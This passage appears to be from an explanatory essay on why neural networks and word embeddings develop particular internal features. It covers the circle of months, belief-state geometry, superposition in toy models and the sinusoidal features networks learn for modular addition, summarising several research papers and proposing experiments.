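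Karkada and colleagues took their statistics from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months fit the assumed pattern well, and their embeddings follow the predicted curves. The activations for months in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, follow them too. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of all 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

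"May" is out of place in the embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma has the same distortion when the prompt is just the name of the month, but the distortion fades from layer to layer when the prompt begins "The month of the year is". I think this exception supports the theory, because a word whose neighbours come from two meanings should be out of place, and context should correct that.

The years from 1700 to 2020 form a line rather than a cycle. The same assumption about intervals produces waves here too, but they trace an open curve, and the faster waves add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models. The curve for real years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much about those years that they aren't interchangeable with the years around them.

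The waves also explain a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the date of an event or the latitude and longitude of a place from a model's activations with a simple linear function. Sine waves of increasing frequency can add up to a good approximation of a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that with *r* directions the error shrinks roughly as

$$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D}$$

where *D* is 1 for time and 2 for a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many directions for dates and four times as many for places.

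The match for places is looser. Karkada and colleagues modelled the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that co-occurrence decreases with distance, and chose the model's two constants by eye. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map in this model and in the embeddings and language models they examined. But they had to leave out Gemma's strongest pattern, because it tracked whether a state's name takes two tokens, as "West Virginia" does.

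The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match, which doesn't explain why a network trained to predict the next word should reproduce a table of word pairs. For embeddings, the theory gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right but usually gets their overall size wrong, because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues that the simple version assumes are absent.

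### Why the circle survives when the month pairs are gone

Karkada and colleagues removed the month pairs by setting every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, the value for independent words. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between months were close to the entries' original values.

The seasonal words that make up for the missing pairs include "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. To model this, give each word *i* a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ and let its probability at time *t* be

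$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where *g* is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. Averaging over all times gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where *K* depends only on *g*. Translation symmetry then holds for all seasonal words, and months are only a few of them. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them.

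In the example of the four seasons, we can set all the similarities among the seasons to zero and add four helper words, say "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Each helper takes the old similarities of its matching season, both to the seasons and to the other helpers, so "ski" has similarity 1 to winter and −0.6 to summer. The largest eigenvalue of the new eight-word matrix is about 2.6, and it occurs twice. In those two directions the seasons again lie on a circle, with about two thirds of the old radius, even though their similarities to each other are now all zero.

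An embedding with enough dimensions to match the whole matrix would have to match the zeros as well. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, it keeps only the strongest patterns, including the yearly rhythm. Karkada and colleagues also recovered the circle from a tiny matrix of the twelve months and ten seasonal words. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help, presumably because they have no season.

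If a feature survives the removal of its supposed cause, that normally casts doubt on the explanation. Here the experiment led to a corrected explanation, in which sentences that mention two months produce only a small part of the circle and most of it comes from seasonal changes in word use across the whole vocabulary.

### Symmetries other than the calendar's

Moving every month along by one is an example of a transformation that leaves the statistics unchanged. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Their condition is

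$$M^\star_{g\cdot x,\; g\cdot y} = M^\star_{x,y}$$

for every transformation *g* and every pair of words *x* and *y*. The embeddings then consist of the group's irreducible representations. These are the basic patterns that the transformations mix among themselves but never with other patterns. For the calendar, they are the familiar sines and cosines.

For the 24 major and minor chords, the transformations are transposing a piece and turning its chords upside down, which swaps major and minor. The full matrix for Bach's chorales has 300 separate entries. Assuming this symmetry reduces them to 19 and still captures 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords captured nearly as much. The strongest pattern is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to arrange the keys.

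The work on stars is less direct, because Storan and colleagues checked for the symmetry in the language models' activations and not in the training text. The finer patterns they found are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. If the similarity of two stars' activations depends only on the angle between the stars in the sky, spherical harmonics follow almost automatically, whatever caused that similarity.

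To connect this to text, they screened 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the co-occurrence of objects tracked their true angles. Embeddings from these books matched the objects' real positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the language model. Selecting the books this way makes the match less surprising, but their simulations suggest that 131,000 tokens of text should give a similarity of about 0.55, and that 32 to 64 times as much text would reach the language model's level.

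Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. No obvious transformation turns "justice" into "mercy" while leaving the statistics of English unchanged.

### What a good predictor has to keep track of

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order and most of the context. Another way to derive features from data is to identify the information any good predictor of the data would need. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the probable state from them.

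Write η for the observer's belief, a row of probabilities with one for each hidden state. Let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from one given state to another. After seeing *x*, the ideal observer's belief becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

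For example, a process might repeat three steps forever: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 can be sure that the random digit is next. An observer who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. Both should therefore give even odds for the next digit. If that digit is 0, the first observer should then predict 0, because the random digit has just passed, while the second should predict 1, because the fixed 0 has just passed. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same because they give the same odds for the next digit would make mistakes one step later.

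Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One process had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. After the network was trained only to predict the next token, a two-dimensional plane in its 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal. The match improved during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

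Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that are useful only for predicting later bits, as the theory predicts. The researchers found these beliefs only when they combined the activations of all layers.

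This is closer to a functional explanation than the co-occurrence theory is, because it identifies what the network would lose without the feature. But it explains why the network has the information better than it explains the shape the information takes. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, even though its beliefs do not lie along simple directions. Good prediction therefore requires the information in some form, and something about training makes that form simple.

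*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on tokens that each combined the outputs of five separate processes. Tracking all the combinations jointly would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks used about 10, even when they were large enough to use all 242. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent on one another, the networks still tracked them separately early in training, even though this predicted less well, and added dimensions only gradually. The data alone can't explain this preference for separate tracking, because it belongs to the learner.

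Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that the approach also works for data that no finite classical model of this kind can generate. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned compact descriptions that use the mathematics of quantum theory, though they ran on ordinary computers. The architecture still seems to affect how a network computes its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions, as moving points to the right place in the space of beliefs.

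These results all come from artificial data, where the researchers know the hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, position within the whole group predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three random control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also had good evidence from intervention. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, though its second-person corner was unreliable. Levinson rightly calls the results preliminary.

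### Planting a ring in ordinary-looking text

A network could assign accurate probabilities to the twelve months without placing January next to December in its internal representation. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether the way a hidden variable changes also determines how a network arranges the variable's values.

Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on the text alone. A control network was trained on text generated with the same eight directions and timing, but the active direction could switch to any of the other seven.

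The new network's activations, averaged for each of the eight states, formed a ring in the right order. Jerpelea points out that this result can mislead, because just after a switch the activations still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and that alone would produce a ring. When the averages included only text from before the first switch in each document, the ring vanished from the two most prominent directions but remained in a less prominent plane, which accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best, whereas its fit in the control networks was unremarkable.

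The directions had no prior connection to each other, and the control differed only in which jumps were possible, so this is good evidence that the dynamics of the data caused the ring. But the evidence comes from a single small setup, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network's predictions depend on the ring.

### Was the circle useful, or is it an imprint?

An imprint is a pattern that the data leaves in a network, whether or not the network uses it. The network could also use the circle of months for calendar arithmetic, since adding four months corresponds to a third of a turn. The statistical derivation neither requires nor rules out this use.

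The contrast is less sharp than it sounds for word embeddings, because their training objective is to reproduce the co-occurrence matrix. In the example with four seasons, the squared entries of the matrix add up to 5.76, and the two directions of the circle account for 5.12 of that, so removing them would make the loss much worse. The circle is therefore useful to an embedding for reproducing how words occur together, not for adding months. The loss rewards accuracy on each pair of words, and the circle results from fitting those pairs rather than from any separate reward for roundness.

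The co-occurrence matrix is not part of a language model's loss. But knowing the time of year helps predict whether "ski" or "beach" comes next, so a state that tracks the time of year probably lowers the loss. This would give the state a selected function, roughly the kind described in the work on beliefs, but it would not show that the circular arrangement has a function of its own.

Evidence that trained models use such features is mixed, but it is fairly strong for beliefs in small networks. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting processes, then replaced the network's belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those implied by the new belief, so the network does use these beliefs. The intervention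 worked less well on other processes they tried.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B's representations of days and months. When they moved activations along the curve through the days, the model's answer passed from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. They conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental". But they intervened at layer 28, ten layers after the one where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. An effect there shows that the model's output depends on the arrangement, but the arithmetic could still have happened elsewhere.

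Feucht and colleagues did find that the model uses circles to add, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. On prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had often computed the correct sum of 30 and then failed to convert it to a month. A model that added by moving around the month circle should not make that mistake.

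Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring. When they moved activations round it at layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. They also found evidence against Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the gaps might represent the time of day. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8% lies outside the plane of the circle, and moving along the circle has almost no effect on the hour the model predicts. These results fit the statistical account, which explains only where the seven words sit and not what lies between them. They fit less well with the idea that the model uses the circle as a dial.

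All these experiments use finished models, so they can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to vary the statistics and the arithmetic independently during training. They could train four small models from scratch, two on ordinary text and two on text in which each document has its own random relabelling of the months. Across the relabelled collection, no two months would be more closely associated than any others, and no month would be linked to snow more than the rest. One model in each pair would also be trained on calendar arithmetic.

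The 144 month prompts that Engels and colleagues used would suit this well, because they combine every starting month with every interval from 1 to 12. Each answer therefore appears exactly once with each starting month and exactly once with each interval. Since counting pairs of words in these sums would give no information about the order of the months, a model could learn the order only by combining the starting month with the interval.

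If the circle appears with ordinary text and never with relabelled text, the statistics of the text produce it, even if the model later puts it to use. If it also appears with relabelled text once the sums are added, arithmetic is enough to produce it. This is quite possible, since networks trained only on modular arithmetic do form circles. GPT-2, which has the circle but almost no arithmetic, already roughly matches one of the four conditions, ordinary text without sums.

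In a large model, the seasonal statistics might form the circle and calendar arithmetic might help keep it. Researchers could check this by removing the plane of the circle at successive training checkpoints and recording which predictions get worse. Worse predictions of words like "ski" would suggest the influence of the statistics, and worse answers to calendar sums would suggest that of arithmetic.

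## Explaining a feature by the demands of the task and the limits of the network

The experiment with relabelled months would change one training pressure and hold the others fixed. Isolating a pressure like this is easiest in a toy model, a small network or simplified task where researchers can fully work out what causes a feature. Two toy models have shaped most of the discussion. The network in one has too little room for everything it should store, and the network in the other has to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.

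### Two features in one dimension

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more features than this has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that much later work has reused. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each standing for one feature that the researchers defined in advance. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to rebuild it:

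$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column *i* of *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants, called biases. The loss is

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* adds to the loss, and represents how useful the feature would be for a real network's task. Elhage and colleagues also varied sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero.

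When two directions overlap, activating one feature also changes the output for the other. A network without the ReLU never benefits from allowing this interference, and performs best when it stores only the *m* most important features. The ReLU makes some interference harmless because it replaces negative outputs with zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Suppose the network stores them in opposite directions, +1 and −1, with no bias. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the features have values 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so both are too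 low by 0.3, the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3 whenever both features are active, which happens with probability *p*²:

$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Alternatively, the network can store one feature perfectly and always guess the other's mean, *p*/2. The cost is then the variance of the feature it dropped:

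$$L_{\text{keep one}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping one feature when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 for sharing and 0.031 for keeping one feature, about nine times as much. At *p* = 1, when both features are always active, the loss is 0.33 for sharing and 0.083 for keeping one.

A network could also shorten the opposite directions to a length of about 0.71 and add a bias of *p*/2. This gives the same loss as keeping one feature at *p* = 1, and slightly less at any lower *p*. So for equally important features, the simplest kind of sharing stops helping above *p* = 4/7, but other kinds can still help. Dropping a feature is a clearer choice when it matters much less than the other and both are nearly always active.

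Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. The way the networks stored the second feature changed abruptly at certain combinations, as a calculation for the simplest arrangements predicts. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when the features were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

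Whether a network represents a feature can also depend on the other features competing for space. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer, and the others moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and put the other four in opposite pairs. The dropped feature would still have lowered the loss if there had been room for it. To explain a feature in a crowded network by its function, one therefore has to argue that it was more useful than what it displaced, not just that it was useful.

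The same kind of network can show what happens when the objective changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes experiments, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, on robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause large errors. Superposition affected how robust the networks were, and making them more or less robust changed how much superposition they had.

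### Identical features that end up differently

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained larger versions with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. Wide networks stored every feature, while narrow ones stored only some, with directions of nearly equal length, and left the rest with almost no length. Because the features were interchangeable in the data, only chance, such as the random starting weights, can explain which ones a narrow network kept.

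The pressure does explain how many it kept. Write *p* for the probability that a feature is active, *v* for its strength when active, σ² for the variance of that strength and *Ē* for the average number of features active at once. When *p* is small, the costs per feature are approximately

$$\text{drop: } p\,\langle v^2\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{store: } p\,\frac{2\sigma^2\bar E}{m}\log\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

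where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of *v*². The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width *m*. The cost of storing one comes from interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The two are similar when the width is around

$$m^* \sim \bar E \log\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

and beyond that width it pays to store everything. The formula depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. With 50 active, raising the total from 10,000 to a million less than doubles the critical width. Trained networks followed this formula closely, and even those below the critical width stored more features than they had dimensions.

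When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the network was more likely to store the common ones and gave them more space. In that case, a feature's frequency helps explain why the network has that feature and not another. The explanation weakens as the features become more alike, and for identical features it explains only how many the network stores.

### When interference helps

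Real features are rarely independent. Elhage and colleagues tested pairs of features that always occur together and found that their networks tended to store the two features in a pair at right angles. If there was too little room for that, the networks put them side by side, and if there was even less, they merged each pair into a single feature.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with 10,000 common words. The network received a list of which words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and had to rebuild the list after compressing it. Interference between related words helped it do this. The network could hardly reproduce "Beatles" when given that word alone, because the word is too rare to get much space of its own. Related words, such as the band members' surnames, improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages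 that contained "Beatles".

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction. The data was the same throughout, so its statistics alone don't determine the shape. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months also formed a ring, which disappeared as the networks grew. An ordered arrangement of the Roman numerals lasted to larger sizes.

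Weight decay had a similar effect to having too few dimensions. Clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and faded at 800, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This happened because weight decay favours smaller weights. Storing *d* features separately and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about *d*, while using the *m* strongest patterns of correlation requires only *m*. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, those totals are about 10,000 and 800.

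Weight decay affects independent features differently from correlated ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that strong weight decay made their networks drop most features, while weak or negative weight decay made them store nearly all. A network can keep its weights smaller by letting correlated features share patterns, but independent features have none in common. The same training pressure can therefore have opposite effects on different data.

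Correlations also make the arrangement of features depend less on a network's random start. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), networks with different random starts arranged their features much more similarly when correlations ran through the whole set of inputs (0.80 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match) than when there were none (about 0.17).

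### Adding on a clock face

These networks only have to store and rebuild their input, whereas modular addition requires a computation. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 wraps round to 2. A network that represented each hour as a magnitude would have to detect that the sum had passed 12 and then subtract 12. A network that represents hours as angles doesn't need this extra step, because a full turn leaves a direction unchanged. Nine o'clock is 270° and five hours is 150°, which makes 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

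To find this direction, a network needs a way to combine two angles with the operations it has. The angle-addition formulas provide one:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 270° and 150°, the cosine of their sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. Once the network has the sine and cosine of each number, it only needs to multiply and add. Even a simple neuron can multiply if it squares its input, because (*u* + *v*)² contains the term 2*uv*. This is a functional explanation of why a network that adds in this way should have features that vary as sines and cosines.

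Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such features in small transformers trained to add modulo 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. One network used mainly five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of 14 means that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle 14 times. For each frequency *k* and each possible answer *c*, the network in effect computed

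$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

and added up the results. This is 1 when *c* is the right answer. With the single frequency 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is almost the same. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it about −2. So there is also a functional explanation for having several frequencies.

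Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output clearly increased the loss, whereas removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the five frequencies have a role function. There is also some evidence about the training pressure, since networks trained without weight decay or another penalty on complexity memorised the training examples and did not learn to add new pairs.

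Prieto and colleagues used the same task to distinguish two sources of circles. In their setup each pair of numbers occurs only once, so no two numbers are more closely associated than any others, and co-occurrence can't explain the circle. They call these features value-coding, because the network stores a quantity it needs for a calculation. Keeping only the sines and cosines in the embeddings left accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. A second network had to output the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west for Denver to Seattle. It learned the cities' coordinates, and the researchers' probe could also locate cities they had left out when fitting it.

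The circle of months in the Wikipedia networks, by contrast, reflects how often the month names appear together. A circle alone therefore doesn't show which pressure produced it. Researchers can check whether its order matches the correlations in the data. If the data has no such correlations, the task is the more likely cause.

### Why sines and cosines, and not something else

The angle-addition formulas show that sines and cosines would help a network, but not that it needs them, since a large enough table of answers would also solve the task. Networks that do use them also differ. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency (56 for a modulus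 of 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

The features seem more stable than the algorithms. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, note that the alternative algorithms still rely on sinusoidal features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that has to add numbers shown as pictures. An explanation based only on the task therefore accounts better for the sines and cosines than for exactly how a network combines them.

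Morwani and colleagues set out to explain why training prefers these features to others that would give equally correct answers. They considered networks with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. For a given example, the margin is the score *f* of the right answer *y* minus the highest score of any wrong answer *y*′. The margin of the whole network is its worst case:

$$h(\theta) = \min_{(x,y)}\Big(f(\theta,x)[y] - \max_{y'\neq y} f(\theta,x)[y']\Big)$$

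Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the method, so the comparison is between networks with weights of the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that when training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible margin. The penalty therefore favours the method that gives the most confident right answers for a given total weight size.

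Morwani and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network of this kind, every solution with the largest margin has neurons that each use a single frequency and together use all the frequencies. Each neuron has one list of weights for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and any list can be written as a mixture of frequencies. A frequency adds to the margin in proportion to the product of its strengths in all three lists, so a neuron adds more margin for the same total squared weight when it uses only one frequency. For example, if each list has total squared weight 1, all in one frequency, the product is 1. If each list divides that total equally between two frequencies, every strength is 1/√2, and the two products add up to only 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71.

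This explanation is much stronger than saying that sines and cosines are useful. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that answers every question correctly without specialised frequencies, but its margin is smaller. The advantage of the sinusoidal features over this equally accurate alternative is therefore their larger margin.

The theorem describes the best solution but does not prove that gradient descent finds it, although the trained networks did approach the predicted margin. It also predicts that every frequency will appear, which fits the simple networks better than the transformer with five frequencies.

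### Chance decides which frequency each neuron gets

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training process of two-layer networks with squaring neurons, trained on the complete table of answers. It proves that each neuron converges to a single frequency with probability 1.

A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a bit of every frequency. Because the gain from a frequency is a product of three strengths, each strength grows at a rate set by the product of the other two. Suppose one frequency has strength 0.6 in all three lists, another has 0.3, and their waves are already in step. The upward push on each strength is then 0.36 for the stronger frequency and only 0.09 for the weaker one. The total size of the weights in each list is fixed at this stage, so as the stronger frequency grows, the others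 have to shrink. For modular addition, He and colleagues proved that the initially dominant frequency takes over and the others fade exponentially fast.

The random starting weights determine which frequency starts out ahead in each neuron, and every frequency is equally likely to win. A wide network will therefore almost certainly contain neurons of every frequency. So the task, the squaring neurons and the width of the network explain why the network has a feature with frequency 14, while the random starting weights explain why a particular neuron has that frequency.

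The proof also covers other groups, including those in which the order of the operations matters. In shuffling three cards, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already examined how networks learn such tasks. The groups have irreducible representations instead of frequencies, and some of those representations consist of matrices. He and colleagues showed that each neuron still settles on one representation (or a closely matched pair) and uses only the simplest kind of matrix within it.

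The networks in the proof are trained on every possible question, so the result doesn't explain why a network generalises from a sample. The exponential rates also apply only to groups in which order doesn't matter. Within these limits, the proof explains both what training favours and where chance affects the outcome, which few explanations of features do.

### Giving a language model a ready-made feature

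If space in a network is valuable, a model should not keep two copies of the same information. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reported an experiment that seems to confirm this in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3,072 dimensions in its main stream of activations. They reserved 16 of these dimensions as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag was supposed to be on when the model needed that topic for what it was writing.

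In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui wrote the correct flag values into every layer themselves, so the model could learn to use them. In the second stage they stopped and trained the model to produce the flags, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{flags}}$$

where *L*_text is the usual prediction error, *L*_flags is the average squared difference between the reserved activations and their correct values, and λ increased gradually.

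The model came to depend on the flags. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and forced the flags for animals and dogs on, the model wrote about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. To test whether the model still had its own copies of the information, they fitted linear probes to the 3,056 unreserved dimensions. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the five flagged topics, compared with 82% for probes on the original model. For finance, a topic without a flag, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

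Ye and Cui attribute the disappearance of the old copy to capacity pressure, meaning that training gradually removes a second copy because it takes up space the model could use for something else. The experiment also fits a simpler explanation. Once the flags supply the same information, damage to the old copy hardly raises the training loss, so gradient descent no longer maintains the copy and further training can degrade it by chance. This could happen even if the model had unlimited room. Biologists face a similar question about cave fish that have lost their eyes. The eyes may have disappeared because maintaining them takes resources, or because selection no longer removes mutations that damage them once the fish live in the dark.

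Ye and Cui's other evidence does not decide between the two. Reserving more dimensions made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect from capacity pressure. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.04 originally, 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. But if the lost space were the main cause, perplexity should have risen more from 64 to 128 than from 16 to 64, and it rose much less. Some of the increase may come from the retraining itself.

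The comparison with finance is also weaker than it looks, because Ye and Cui built their training texts around the five flagged topics. Retraining might have changed how the model represents those topics even without any flags. Retraining the model on the same texts with no reserved dimensions would test this. The probes were linear and were applied to a single layer, so the information could have moved to another layer or taken a form that linear probes miss.

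A direct test of capacity pressure would repeat the procedure in models of different widths, or give the model several hundred blank dimensions along with the flags. The extra room should help the old copies survive if lack of space causes the erosion, but make little difference if lack of upkeep causes it. Ye and Cui's main experiments don't include such a comparison. They show convincingly that a model can come to rely on a feature that researchers installed, but they provide weaker evidence that this happens because it saves space.

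### When a toy explanation applies to a large model

A toy model can show that a pressure can produce a feature. To conclude that it did so in a large model, researchers need evidence that the same pressure is present there, that the large model shows the signature the toy model predicts, and that changing the pressure changes the feature. Simon and colleagues add that a good theory should state where it stops applying, as theories in physics do. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes, and the work on correlated words suggests that their caution was justified.

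There is good reason to think that the pressure towards superposition is present. A language model typically has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions, and most of these tokens and concepts are absent from any given sentence. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are more common in later layers, where features are more specialised and therefore rarer.

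The evidence for the signature is mixed. Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Their toy model predicts that when a network stores all its features with overlap, the average squared overlap and the part of the loss due to limited width should both fall in proportion to 1/*m*. In the language models, overlaps between the output directions for different tokens fell roughly this way, and the loss fell as 1/*m* to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. However, random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the overlaps show that the space is crowded but not that training arranged the directions to limit interference. The loss is better evidence, although Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts the same power for a different reason, at least for networks with plenty of spare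 capacity.

Less evidence comes from changing the pressure. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width given by the same formula as *m*\*, the networks' loss stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. They varied the available room, but measured the loss and not which features survived. Liu and colleagues also leave the pressure itself partly unexplained. They used negative weight decay to produce strong superposition in their toy model, but language models reach it without negative weight decay. They suggest that the different loss function may be responsible, but did not study the question.

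Llama-3.1-8B uses circles for addition, as toy models trained to add modulo 113 do, but the toy models would not predict that its circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. The general explanation does fit these periods, since the digits of decimal numbers wrap around at 10. To test it, researchers could train two small language models on the same texts and sums, writing the numbers in base 10 for one and in base 12 for the other. If the way digits wrap around produces the circles, those in the second model should repeat every 12 steps, or every 2, 3, 4 or 6, and none should repeat every 5.

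## Does recurrence across networks show that a feature was needed?

Retraining a large model to see whether a feature disappears is expensive, so researchers often argue from models that already exist. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and simple word embeddings all arrange the months in a circle, even though different people trained them on different text. It is tempting to conclude that networks need the circle. The argument has four steps:

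1. Separately trained networks share a feature.
2. If the feature had arisen by accident in one of them, it probably wouldn't appear in the others.
3. So something common to their training produced it.
4. What they had in common was a task that required the feature.

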